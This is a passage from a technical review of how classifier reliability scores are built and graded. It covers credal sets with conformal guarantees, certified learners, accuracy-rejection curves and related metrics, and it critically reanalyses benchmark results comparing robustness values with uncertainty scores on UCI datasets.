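This version requires choosing a radius, which robustness quantification avoids. But its premise is easier to satisfy than the one behind a robustness value, because the limit only has to hold for the distribution of the scores, and each item has a single score. However many features there are, 5% contamination reduces coverage by at most 5%. Global robustness protects one prediction for one combination of features, so 0.1% contamination may overturn that prediction if it all falls on that combination.

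### Credal sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction can also choose the radius of a credal set from data. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) does this for items that many people have labelled, so each item has a distribution over the classes instead of a single class. The score of a calibration item is the distance between its predicted distribution and the distribution of its labels. The credal set for a new item contains every distribution whose distance from the prediction is within the conformal threshold. If the items are exchangeable, this set contains the new item's label distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

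This guarantee provides what a robustness value lacks, which is evidence about how far the predictions tend to be from the truth. Suppose the distance is total variation and the threshold is 0.15. A predicted class then remains the most probable one throughout the credal set if its margin is above 0.3, because overturning it means moving half the margin to the runner-up. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the classifier makes such a prediction and is wrong about which class is most probable for at most 10% of all items. (The error rate among only the items with a margin above 0.3 can be higher.)

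Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on ChaosNLI, which has 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. With 500 pairs for calibration, the average coverage over ten random splits matched or exceeded the target.

Labels from 100 people only approximate the true distribution. A second theorem covers this case if the error in the score is below a limit $e$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. One then calibrates with an error rate of $(\alpha-\delta)/(1-\delta)$ and adds $e$ to the threshold. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the stricter rate is 5.3%. How to choose $e$ and $\delta$ is an open problem. Without this correction, the sets in simulations still nearly always reached the target for the true distributions, even with a single label per item, because noisy labels led to larger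 sets.

The method needs many labels per item, which few datasets have. The sets were also hard to compute, so the 2024 paper approximated them by checking 19,969 possible distributions over three classes. The 2025 paper describes them exactly for total variation, and *probly* (2026), a software package for uncertainty in machine learning, includes that version.

The guarantee can also make the sets very large. To measure this, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025) turned credal sets into sets of classes. For each item, they chose the smallest set that would contain the true class with at least 90% probability under every distribution in the credal set. For example, if A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C at most 0.1, the set {A, B} is enough. Some classes are included only with a certain probability, so set sizes are averages.

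The table compares this with calibrating the sets of classes directly, so that at least 90% of items meet the 90% requirement. As a baseline, the column headed "Ignoring the item" shows the average set size when one includes each class at random with a probability of 90%, whatever the item. This also meets the requirement. QualityMRI contains 310 medical scans that radiologists rated for image quality.

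| Data | Classes | Calibration items | Ignoring the item | Via 90% credal sets | Calibrated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2,000 | 9.0 | 6.55 | 1.40 |
| ChaosNLI | 3 | 311 | 2.7 | 2.69 | 2.39 |
| QualityMRI | 2 | 31 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 1.93 |

On CIFAR-10, the credal route needed more than four times as many classes. One radius applies to every photograph, so the photographs with the worst predictions determine the size of all the sets. When the credal sets had to contain the true distribution for only 80% of photographs, the average fell from 6.55 to 1.72 classes.

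For the scans, neither method did better than ignoring the image. An average of 1.80 means that practically every credal set included distributions favouring each of the two classes, so a credal classifier would have returned both for almost every scan. The network had only about 250 scans to learn from, and its predictions were poor. The method kept its guarantee by making the credal sets so large that they gave almost no information.

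The guarantee for conformalised credal sets also requires exchangeability, so it does not extend to shifted data. Directly calibrated sets have the same limitation. In the noise experiment, 90% of photographs met the 90% requirement at the lowest noise level, and 57% did at the highest.

### Learners that certify correct answers

Individual predictions can be guaranteed correct under any shift in the features, given a strong assumption about the classes. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a known collection of rules contains one that is right for every item, both in training and in use. The learner keeps every rule that makes no mistakes on the training set. If these rules agree about a new item, their answer must be correct, because the perfect rule is one of them. Otherwise, the learner abstains.

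Suppose illness depends only on whether a patient's temperature is above some unknown threshold. In the training set, the warmest healthy patient has a temperature of 37.4 degrees and the coolest ill patient 38.2. Any threshold between these values fits the data, so a patient at 39 degrees is certainly ill and one at 37 is certainly healthy. The learner abstains for a patient at 37.8. The learner's diagnoses are correct at any hospital where the same threshold applies, even if no patient there resembles anyone in the training set.

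The price is the number of abstentions, which depends on the shift. If 5% of patients at the first hospital have temperatures between 37.4 and 38.2 degrees but 40% at the second do, the learner abstains eight times as often at the second. Balcan and colleagues bound the share of items that get a certified answer. For a large enough training set, and averaged over training sets, it is at least

$$1 - \Theta\,e - \delta,$$

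where $e$ and $\delta$ can be made smaller by collecting more data. The number of training examples needed grows with $1/e^2$ and with the complexity of the rules. $\Theta$ measures how much the shift magnifies disagreement. To calculate it, one takes all the rules that differ from the perfect one on at most a share $r$ of training items, finds the share of new items on which any of these rules disagree, and divides by $r$. $\Theta$ is the largest such ratio for any $r$ of at least $e$.

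For a threshold rule with temperatures spread evenly, $\Theta$ is 2, because the rules' thresholds can lie on either side of the true one. If temperatures near the threshold are ten times as common at the new hospital, $\Theta$ is 20. With $e = 0.01$, the limit on abstentions rises from about 2% to about 20%, plus $\delta$ in both cases.

Balcan and colleagues contrast their guarantee with certified adversarial robustness, which a classifier can achieve by giving every input the same answer. Robustness values have a similar weakness. A classifier that assigns every patient a 99% probability of being healthy has an odds-ratio robustness of 0.99 for all of them, including those who are ill.

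The assumption of a perfect rule excludes aleatoric uncertainty, because two patients with the same features would always have the same diagnosis. It also excludes concept shift. If no rule is perfect, the learner can keep every rule whose training error is below some limit and answer only when they all agree. The guarantee is then weaker, because agreement no longer proves that the answer is correct. Applying the method to neural networks is an open problem. A flexible network can usually fit a small training set while giving either answer for a new item, so a learner that keeps all such networks would abstain almost every time.

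## How reliability scores and set-valued predictions are graded

A robustness value of 0.22 and a class probability of 0.875 are on different scales, so one cannot compare them directly. But each can rank the predictions for a test set from least to most reliable, and one can then check whether the wrong predictions come first. Any number that can rank predictions in this way is a *reliability score*.

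### The accuracy-rejection curve

The usual check is the *accuracy-rejection curve*. To draw it, one rejects predictions in order, starting with the least reliable, and plots the accuracy of the remaining predictions against the share rejected. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009) proposed the curve for diagnoses based on gene activity.

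Suppose a classifier makes five predictions and a score orders them, from least to most reliable, as wrong, right, wrong, right, right.

| Predictions rejected | Right among the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The area under the curve is the average of these accuracies, about 0.80. The best order, with both wrong predictions first, gives 0.87, and the worst gives 0.29. A random order gives 0.60 on average, because a random subset of the predictions has the same expected accuracy as the full set.

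Nadeem and colleagues only suggested, in their conclusion, that the area might be useful. Detavernier and De Bock then used it to compare robustness with uncertainty. In the original definition, every curve ends at 100% accuracy when no predictions remain. Including that point would raise the area in the example to 0.84 but would not change which of two scores has the larger area.

Errors near the reliable end of the order cost the most, because they remain in the calculation longest. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes the area under the corresponding error curve as a weighted count of errors. With $n$ predictions, an error in position $j$, counted from the most reliable, reduces the area under the accuracy-rejection curve by

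$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac{1}{k}.$$

With five predictions, the penalty for an error is 0.46 in the most reliable position and 0.04 in the least reliable position. With 1,000 predictions, the first penalty is about 7,500 times the second.

### Why the area compares scores and not classifiers

The area depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy before any rejection, its *base accuracy*. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe the best curve that a classifier with base accuracy $a$ could have. If one keeps a share $c$ of the predictions, the highest possible accuracy is 1 as long as $c$ is at most $a$, and $a/c$ after that. The area under this curve is

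$$a + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{c}\,dc = a\,(1-\ln a).$$

A classifier that is right 70% of the time has an area under the accuracy-rejection curve of about 0.95 if its reliability scores rank all its errors below its correct predictions. A classifier that is right 95% of the time has about the same area even if its scores are random numbers. The area is therefore useful for comparing several scores for the same classifier, but not for showing which classifier has the better scores.

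Even for one classifier, aleatoric uncertainty can make the best possible curve unattainable. If every prediction has a 90% chance of being right, no score based on the features can be expected to achieve an area above 0.90, although the formula above gives a maximum of 0.995. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance to the best curve the selective classification gap. They bound it by a sum of terms for this unavoidable noise, the model's errors, ranking mistakes and the limited size of the test set, and add a further term for shift and imperfect training.

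The area also depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can be used to compare robustness values with probabilities. But a score can have a perfect area even if its values are meaningless as probabilities or distances. Two systems with errors in the same positions also have the same area even if one's errors are much more harmful, as *UtilityBench* (2026) proves for the area under the error curve. For example, a score that puts a missed cancer near the reliable end gets the same area as one that puts a false alarm in the same position.

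### When curves cross

One score may be better when few predictions can be rejected and another when many can. Suppose score A rejects the five predictions in the order wrong, right, right, right, wrong, and score B rejects them in the order right, wrong, wrong, right, right. After one rejection, the accuracy is 75% with A and 50% with B. After three, it is 50% with A and 100% with B. B has the larger area, 0.75 compared with 0.50 for A, but a hospital with time to check only one prediction in five should use A.

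Curves also cross in practice. Nadeem and colleagues compared classifiers that each ranked predictions by their own probabilities and found crossing curves in 43 of 90 experiments. In one experiment with 50 training examples, a support vector machine was right about 87% of the time and a random forest 85%, but the forest did better when each could reject half the cases. On breast-cancer data, Detavernier and De Bock found that the curves for entropy and global robustness crossed and that the areas under them were almost the same, at 0.9968 and 0.9961.

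The remedy is to report the accuracy at the rejection rates that matter to the user, as Detavernier and De Bock did in September 2026 in addition to reporting the area under the curve. The curve is also noisy at high rejection rates. With 100 test predictions and a rejection rate of 90%, only ten remain, so a single error changes the accuracy by ten percentage points.

### Corrections for base accuracy

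Researchers have proposed several corrections for comparing different classifiers. The *excess area* is the area under the best possible curve minus the area under the actual one. Rabanser and Papernot show that it equals their gap, averaged over all rejection rates. However, it still depends on base accuracy $a$. For random scores it is $a(1-\ln a) - a = -a\ln a$, which is 0.31 for a classifier with 60% accuracy but 0.09 for one with 90%, although the scores are equally useless. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* proposes dividing the excess area by its value for random scores, so that random scores get 1 and perfect scores get 0.

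Another option is the ROC-AUC for errors, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. The original example has six such pairs, and the score orders five of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 regardless of the base accuracy.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a measure that takes both accuracy and ranking into account. They divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions, rather than by the number accepted, and average the result over all rejection rates. With a base accuracy of $a$ and a ROC-AUC for errors of $R$, this gives

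$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-R)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

This is the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, the first is wrong and ranks above the second. Lower values are better.

To see how the measures differ, suppose the classifier in the original example now gets its least reliable prediction right. The order of the predictions stays the same, and one error remains.

| Measure | Better if | Two errors | One error |
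|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the accuracy-rejection curve | Higher | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Excess area | Lower | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| ROC-AUC for errors | Higher | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| AUGRC | Lower | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The excess area and the ROC-AUC both get worse, because the improvement removed an error that was easy to detect. Someone who chose between the classifiers by either measure would pick the one that makes more mistakes.

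The uncorrected area handles this case well, but Traub and colleagues object that it gives too much weight to a few confident errors. On CIFAR-10, it gave a better score to one method than to another that had higher accuracy and a better ranking. A handful of the better method's 446 errors decided the result. These were near the reliable end, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Replacing the area with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets.

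When the classifier is fixed, as in most tests of robustness values, these four metrics produce only two distinct rankings of the scores. The area and the excess area differ by a constant, so they give the same ranking. AUGRC is a linear function of the ROC-AUC, so those two also agree. The area and the excess area penalise errors more heavily when they occur among the predictions rated most reliable. A hospital that will act on only those predictions therefore has a reason to prefer the area, while frequent wrong labels in the test set are a reason to prefer AUGRC.

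### Choosing a threshold, and keeping it after a shift

To use a score, a hospital has to choose a threshold below which it rejects predictions. It could take labelled data that the classifier has not trained on and choose the threshold that accepts the most predictions while keeping their error rate below 5%. With few data, however, a threshold may meet the target by luck.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) guards against this by calculating an upper limit on the error rate for each threshold. If a threshold accepts 59 predictions and all are right, the true error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. If one accepted prediction is wrong, the threshold must accept 93 to support the same conclusion. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so Gogulapati divides the 5% chance that a limit is wrong by 315, the number of combinations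 of score, threshold and sample size in the experiment. A threshold then has to accept at least 171 images without error.

With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a 5% target, the entropy threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the classifier got 2.05% of those wrong. With 250 images, two of the five scores yielded no certified threshold. The experiment used one training run and no shifted images.

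The certificate assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the labelled data. Suppose a score divides patients into clear cases, for which the hospital accepts the classifier's prediction, and unclear ones, which doctors check by hand. At the first hospital, where the labelled data were collected, the classifier is wrong for 5% of the clear cases and 30% of the unclear ones. At the second, it is wrong for 15% and 50%. The score still separates easier cases from harder ones, but the error rate among accepted predictions is three times the 5% target. The share of predictions that doctors must check can also change. It rises from 20% to 60% if 80% of patients are clear cases at the first hospital but only 40% are at the second.

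Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested systems that detect cars with laser scanners. They chose thresholds in one condition to limit the share of false detections among those accepted, then applied them in another. Assuming that scans are independent, the data showed that this share exceeded the limit for some thresholds at far distances, in rain and with a different detector. In rain, the ROC-AUC for errors did not fall, so a test of the ranking alone would have missed the problem. Some thresholds still met the limit in the new condition, but they rejected most of the correct detections.

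However, consecutive scans from one drive are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of individual scans, neither of their two datasets was large enough to show that any target was met, and neither showed that any threshold failed. Hospital data with ten scans of one patient would have the same problem.

Checking a threshold at a new hospital therefore requires labelled patients from that hospital, independent of each other and chosen at random from those whose predictions the threshold accepts. The 59 error-free cases are a minimum for a 5% target. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance that 59 cases contain no error is only 30%, so a good threshold would usually need more cases. Labels from checking rejected predictions don't show the error rate among accepted ones, so the hospital has to check some accepted predictions too.

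When only the distribution of features has changed, weights like those in weighted conformal prediction can partly replace new labels. Capping very large weights makes the result less variable but generally introduces bias, according to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026).

### Discounted accuracy for sets of classes

A credal classifier's output is neither simply right nor wrong when it returns several classes. *Discounted accuracy* gives a set 1 point divided by its size if it contains the true class, and nothing otherwise. If $Y_i$ is the set for item $i$ and $c_i$ its true class, the score for $n$ items is

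$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad x_i = \begin{cases} 1/|Y_i| & \text{if } c_i \in Y_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This gives no credit for admitting ignorance. With two classes, a classifier that always returns both scores 0.5, the same as one that tosses a coin. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating Credal Classifiers by Utility-Discounted Predictive Accuracy*, argue that someone who dislikes risk should prefer the first. It earns half a point for every patient, while the coin earns a full point or nothing. They therefore convert each $x_i$ into a utility before averaging, with one of two functions:

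$$u_{65}(x) = -0.6x^2 + 1.6x, \qquad u_{80}(x) = -1.2x^2 + 2.2x.$$

The names refer to the value of a set of two classes that contains the true one.

| Size of a set with the true class | Discounted accuracy | $u_{65}$ | $u_{80}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Suppose two classifiers decide whether 100 patients are ill. For 80 patients, both return the same single class, and 76 of those answers are right. For the other 20, the cautious classifier returns both classes, while the other guesses and is right for 10. Discounted accuracy gives both classifiers 0.86. The guesser also scores 0.86 under $u_{65}$ and $u_{80}$, since these score single-class answers the same way. The cautious classifier scores $(76 + 20\times 0.65)/100 = 0.89$ under $u_{65}$ and 0.92 under $u_{80}$.

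If the second classifier is right for 14 of the 20 difficult patients, its score rises to 0.90, which beats the cautious classifier under $u_{65}$ but loses under $u_{80}$. With two classes, returning both scores higher on average than returning one when the single answer would be right less than 50% of the time under discounted accuracy, 65% under $u_{65}$ and 80% under $u_{80}$. Choosing a function therefore means deciding how much a doctor values "don't know" compared with a wrong diagnosis, which depends on what happens next. If a cheap second test is available, even a credit of 0.80 for "don't know" may be too low.

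With two classes, returning both is the same as rejecting the prediction, so these scores can also grade a point on an accuracy-rejection curve. If a classifier rejects a share $\rho$ of instances and has accuracy $A$ on the rest, its score under $u_{65}$ is $(1-\rho)A + 0.65\rho$. With three or more classes, a set carries more information than a rejection, but if it contains the true class, its score depends only on its size. For a patient with a cold, "cold or flu" gets the same credit as "cold or meningitis", although the second leaves the doctor with a much harder decision.

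### Coverage and set size

Conformal prediction and other methods with a guarantee need a different test. Evaluators compare each method's *coverage*, the share of test items whose sets contain the true class, with the target, and also report the average set size. If two methods reach the target, the one with smaller sets is more informative.

Average coverage can hide failures in a group such as patients with rare diseases, and also among patients whose output looks most definite. Suppose there are two classes and 1,000 patients. For 500 patients the method returns both classes, so the true one is always included. For the other 500 it returns a single class and is right for 400. Coverage is $900/1{,}000$, exactly the 90% target, but a doctor who acts on the single-class answers will be wrong for one in five of those patients.

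Evaluators should therefore calculate coverage separately for each set size and for groups such as age bands or hospitals, although the estimates are noisy for small groups. If a test set includes 20 children and the true coverage for children is 90%, there is a 13% chance that the sets contain the true class for 16 or fewer, so an observed coverage of 80% would be weak evidence of a problem.

Calibrating separately within each group gives each one its own guarantee, but as Patel and Jung note, these guarantees become uninformative when a group has little data. For a 90% target, conformal prediction has to return every class for everyone in a group with fewer than nine calibration patients.

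## Test results with small training sets and shifted data

Robustness values are worth computing only if they rank predictions better than the usual uncertainty scores, or improve the ranking when combined with them. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 test this, first on artificial data and then on public datasets.

### An artificial problem with a known shift

In the first of these papers, Detavernier and De Bock used the artificial problem described earlier, with three classes and four features, because it let them control the size of the training set and the amount of shift. They drew training sets of 25, 50 or 100 examples from a mixture of the test distribution and a random one, with a weight of 0, 0.2 or 0.4 on the random one. For each of the nine combinations, they generated ten random distributions and drew ten training sets from each mixture. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on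 each of the 100 sets, tested it on 1,000 items, and averaged the curves of accuracy against the share of predictions accepted.

The smallest training sets have 25 examples, fewer than the 26 parameters naive Bayes has to estimate from them. Only about seven of the examples belong to the rarest class.

With 100 examples and no shift, global and local robustness ranked predictions about as well as the uncertainty scores. As the training sets got smaller or the shift got larger, the curves for the uncertainty scores fell. The curves for robustness stayed relatively high and dropped considerably only with 25 examples and the largest shift. Local robustness did slightly better than global robustness with small training sets and no shift, while global robustness did better with small training sets and shifted data. The robustness results also varied less between training sets than the results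 for the uncertainty scores.

The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of the areas under them, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is. The curve for epistemic uncertainty may also be unreliable, because the paper's formula for it has the opposite sign to the one in the March 2026 paper. This may be only a misprint. But if the experiment used the printed formula, the items on which the ensemble disagreed most would have counted as the most reliable, and epistemic uncertainty would look much worse than it is. The other scores do not depend on this formula.

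Detavernier and De Bock concluded that the extra protection against shift involved no trade-off, since robustness was also competitive under ordinary conditions. But all 900 training sets relate to one test distribution with only 72 possible combinations of feature values, and real datasets often have many more.

### Fourteen public datasets

In March 2026, Detavernier and De Bock compared the same kinds of score on 14 datasets from the UCI repository, a widely used public collection. The datasets have 148 to 3,000 items, 7 to 29 features and two to five classes. They include census records, credit applications, heart scans and school results. The researchers removed continuous features and any items with missing values, then used 60% of each dataset for training and 40% for testing, unless the dataset came with its own test set. They tested naive Bayes and generative forests of 30 trees.

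They also made the task harder for naive Bayes by limiting the training set to 50, 100 or 200 examples and corrupting 0%, 10% or 20% of its feature values. Each corrupted value was replaced with another of the feature's possible values, chosen at random. The paper sometimes calls this label noise, although it changes only the features, not the classes. They averaged these results over seven random draws of training and test data. The paper gives figures for all 14 datasets only at the hardest combination, 50 examples and 20% corruption.

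The table shows the area under the accuracy-rejection curve for five of the eight scores, averaged over the 14 datasets from the published results. A difference of 0.01 corresponds to one percentage point of accuracy, averaged over all rejection rates.

| Score | Naive Bayes, standard | Naive Bayes, 50 corrupted examples | Forests, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.893 | 0.829 | 0.847 |
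| Total uncertainty | 0.896 | 0.834 | 0.879 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.880 | 0.827 | 0.886 |
| Global robustness | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.861 |
| Local robustness | 0.887 | 0.842 | 0.896 |

For naive Bayes in the standard setting, local robustness has the largest area on 6 of the 14 datasets, more than any other score. Detavernier and De Bock emphasise this count, but it makes local robustness look better than the averages do. The six uncertainty scores are similar to one another and share the largest areas on the other eight datasets. Compared with total uncertainty alone, local robustness is better on six datasets, worse on seven and equal on one. Its average area is also about 0.01 lower, because the margins are larger where it is worse. On the heart scans, for example, its area is 0.892, compared with 0.950 for total uncertainty.

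The results with 50 corrupted examples are more favourable to local robustness, which has the largest area on nine datasets and the highest average, 0.842 compared with 0.834 for total uncertainty. All the scores do worse than in the standard setting, but the average falls less for local robustness (0.044) than for total uncertainty (0.062). This agrees with the artificial experiment, in which the advantage of robustness also grew as conditions got worse.

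The evidence from these 14 datasets is modest. Local robustness beats total uncertainty on ten of them, but it would win on at least ten about 9% of the time even if the two scores were equally likely to win on each dataset. The datasets are also not fully independent, since two concern solar flares and two concern school results.

The hardest setting combines few training examples with corrupted features, so the averages cannot show which of the two matters more. The paper shows all nine combinations for only one dataset, on students' results in Portuguese. On that dataset, the gap between robustness and uncertainty grew with fewer examples and with more corruption, but the effect of corruption was clearer.

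A plausible explanation for the advantage is that local robustness lowers the rank of predictions that depend on very small estimated probabilities. As the earlier example with a probability of 0.001 showed, the lower rank is justified when such an estimate comes mostly from smoothing, as it does with 50 examples. When the estimate is based on thousands of examples, good predictions can end up too low in the ranking. Detavernier and De Bock leave open why and when robustness helps, and they note that the trend does not appear on every dataset.

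### Forests and their overconfident predictions

For generative forests, local robustness has the largest area on seven datasets and the largest average area. Its average is 0.017 higher than that of total uncertainty, but about two thirds of this difference comes from the two datasets on school results. On the mathematics dataset, the area is 0.962 for local robustness, 0.875 for total uncertainty and 0.777 for the highest class probability.

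The class probabilities of generative forests are a weak indicator of which predictions are reliable. In the September 2026 experiments, Detavernier and De Bock rejected the forests' predictions in order of their highest class probability, starting with the lowest. Accuracy was 85.3% after they rejected a quarter of the predictions but only 81.4% after they rejected 90%, so the predictions that the forests were most certain about were wrong more often than many less certain ones. Local robustness is therefore useful for generative forests, but it would offer less improvement for a classifier with better probabilities.

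### Where global robustness does worse than chance

Global robustness did well on the artificial problem, but it has the lowest average in both naive Bayes columns of the table. Its worst result is on SPECT Heart, a set of heart scans, where its area for naive Bayes is 0.574, while the uncertainty scores all reach at least 0.94.

An area of 0.574 is worse than a random order would give. A classifier with base accuracy $a$ can have an area of at most $a(1-\ln a)$, as explained in the section on grading. The best uncertainty score on this dataset reaches 0.9505, so naive Bayes must be right at least 70% of the time. A random order gives an average area equal to the base accuracy, which here is at least 0.70. Global robustness must therefore have put many wrong predictions near the reliable end. By the same calculation, it also did worse than chance on this dataset with 50 corrupted examples,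 where its area is 0.662. It did worse than chance with forests too, where its area is 0.900 and the base accuracy must be at least 95%.

The problem with large numbers of features, described earlier, does not fully explain this failure. SPECT Heart has 22 features, while the datasets on school results have 29, yet global robustness does well on the Portuguese results. With 50 corrupted examples, global robustness has an area of 0.903 on that dataset, the highest of any score.

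The difference may depend on whether unusual items are harder or easier to classify than typical ones. Ranking predictions for rare feature combinations as less reliable helps if, for example, students with unusual combinations are harder to classify. But if patients with unusual scans are easier to classify because they are clearly ill, the same approach ranks correct predictions among the least reliable. A user would need labelled data to find out which situation applies.

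### Does combining robustness and uncertainty help?

Detavernier and De Bock argue that robustness and uncertainty measure different aspects of reliability, so that a combination should do better than either. Since the two kinds of score have different scales, they combine positions in the rankings. If $n_u$ is a prediction's position when one sorts by uncertainty and $n_r$ its position when one sorts by robustness, both counted from the least reliable, the combined ranking sorts by

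$$h = \gamma\, n_u + (1-\gamma)\, n_r.$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the uncertainty ranking, and setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the robustness ranking. Suppose prediction A ranks first by uncertainty and fourth by robustness, while prediction B ranks second by both. With $\gamma = 0.5$, A has a value of 2.5 and B has a value of 2, so B is rejected first.

The best weight differs between datasets. The first version of the method, which Detavernier and De Bock published in December 2025, uses the weight that gives the largest area on the training set. This can overfit, because the classifier was trained on the classes of those items. The March 2026 version therefore moves the weight towards 0 or 1 and uses five-fold cross-validation to choose the direction and distance. For example, it might move a weight of 0.6 halfway to 1, giving 0.8, or halfway to 0, giving 0.3.

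In March, Detavernier and De Bock combined robustness with aleatoric uncertainty for naive Bayes and with total uncertainty for forests. Their claim that the combination wins in most cases is true only if ties count as wins. The table shows how often the combined ranking had a larger, equal or smaller area than the better of its two parts.

| Classifier and robustness value | Beats both parts | Equals the better part | Worse than the better part |
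|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, local | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Naive Bayes, global | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Forests, local | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Forests, global | 1 | 9 | 4 |

The combination beats both parts in only 15 of the 56 cases. Most of the ties occur because the method chose a weight of exactly 0 or 1, which uses one score and ignores the other. It chose such a weight on 12 of the 14 datasets for forests with local robustness. The score it keeps is sometimes the worse one. For naive Bayes on the Portuguese results, it used only uncertainty and got an area of 0.931, while robustness alone would have given 0.944. The best weight on the test set was 0.01.

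The strongest evidence for combining the scores comes from naive Bayes with global robustness. Global robustness ranks predictions poorly by itself, but adding it to aleatoric uncertainty improved the ranking on nine datasets, possibly because it includes how common the features are, which the class probabilities do not show. The average area rises only from 0.894 with aleatoric uncertainty alone to 0.897 with global robustness added, or 0.898 with local robustness added instead.

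A small difference in area can matter at a particular rejection rate. In December 2025, Detavernier and De Bock combined entropy with global robustness on breast-cancer data, and the area rose only from 0.9968 to 0.9978. But when they rejected 10% of the predictions, the combination raised accuracy on the rest by more than a percentage point and removed more than half of the remaining errors. They therefore suggest choosing the weight to suit the rejection rate a user needs.

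A mixture of the two rankings would often have performed best on the test set. For local robustness, the best weight was strictly between 0 and 1 on 12 datasets for naive Bayes and on 13 for forests. But when many weights are compared on the test set itself, a mixture will often come out best by luck, so these counts do not show how much a better tuning method could gain.

No published test of the combination of robustness and uncertainty involves distribution shift. Shift would be a hard test because the method learns from the training set how to weight the two measures. If it learns to rely on uncertainty from one hospital's training data, it will also do so at a second hospital, even if a large shift there makes robustness the better guide.

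### Three neighbourhoods and ten repetitions

The September 2026 paper compares local robustness under the three kinds of neighbourhood described earlier. It uses 11 of the 14 datasets, leaving out heart disease, lymphography and nursery-school applications. Detavernier and De Bock repeated the whole procedure ten times with new random splits, except where a dataset has a fixed split. They did not test shifted data.

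The table shows the average accuracy on the remaining predictions after rejecting 10% or 90% of them, followed by the area.

| Score | Naive Bayes: 10% | 90% | Area | Forests: 10% | 90% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, chi-squared | 82.2% | 93.1% | 0.884 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 0.880 |
| Local, total variation | 82.0% | 91.7% | 0.877 | 84.0% | 90.5% | 0.880 |
| Local, contamination | 82.1% | 92.6% | 0.881 | 83.8% | 90.2% | 0.878 |
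| Total uncertainty | 82.5% | 92.3% | 0.882 | 84.1% | 87.8% | 0.871 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 81.9% | 92.5% | 0.877 | 83.7% | 91.7% | 0.877 |
| Highest class probability | 82.2% | 91.6% | 0.879 | 83.8% | 81.4% | 0.842 |

The rejection rate matters more here than the choice of neighbourhood, which matters little, particularly for forests. A hospital that checks the least reliable 10% of predictions by hand would do best with total uncertainty for either classifier. But for naive Bayes, the advantage over chi-squared robustness is only 0.3 percentage points, or fewer than three extra correct predictions among 900 accepted ones. If the hospital accepts only the most reliable 10%, chi-squared robustness is best for naive Bayes and epistemic uncertainty for forests.

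Total and epistemic uncertainty require training ten more classifiers, but robustness doesn't. Detavernier and De Bock see this as an important advantage of robustness, because retraining can take a lot of computation and is impossible for someone who has the classifier but not its training data. The highest class probability doesn't require retraining either, and for naive Bayes it does almost as well as the robustness values.

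The differences between methods also shrank when the experiment was repeated. In March, on the same 11 datasets, total uncertainty led local contamination by 0.013 for naive Bayes, while local contamination led by 0.024 for forests. In September, these leads were 0.001 and 0.007. The set-ups differ slightly, since the later one uses 25 trees per forest and test sets of at most 500 items, but the comparison suggests that the random choice of test items caused much of the difference reported in March.

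### A conflicting result for the odds-ratio score

Lassance and De Bock compared their odds-ratio robustness with the earlier robustness value for generative forests, using 15 datasets and 15 random splits of each. They show curves for two datasets. On one, both values ranked predictions well, and the odds-ratio value was slightly better. On the other, a dataset of 4,424 students, the forest-based value ranked predictions poorly and the odds-ratio value did much better. They report similar behaviour on the other datasets and therefore used only the odds-ratio value in the rest of their work.

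This is hard to reconcile with the results of Detavernier and De Bock. With two classes, the odds-ratio value gives the same ranking as the highest class probability. Ten of the 14 datasets in the March benchmark have two classes, and local robustness did better than the highest class probability for forests on nine of those ten. The odds-ratio value would therefore also have done worse than local robustness on those nine.

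Lassance and De Bock noticed that their result differs from earlier findings that favoured local robustness. They suggest this may be because the earlier work covered only naive Bayes or only discrete features. The March benchmark makes the first explanation less likely, because it includes forests. The second fits most of their 15 datasets, since 12 consist mainly of continuous features. But in the student records, where the forest-based value did badly, only 19% of the features are continuous, the lowest share of any dataset. The cause remains unclear, and a simple way to look for it would be to test both values on the same forests and datasets.

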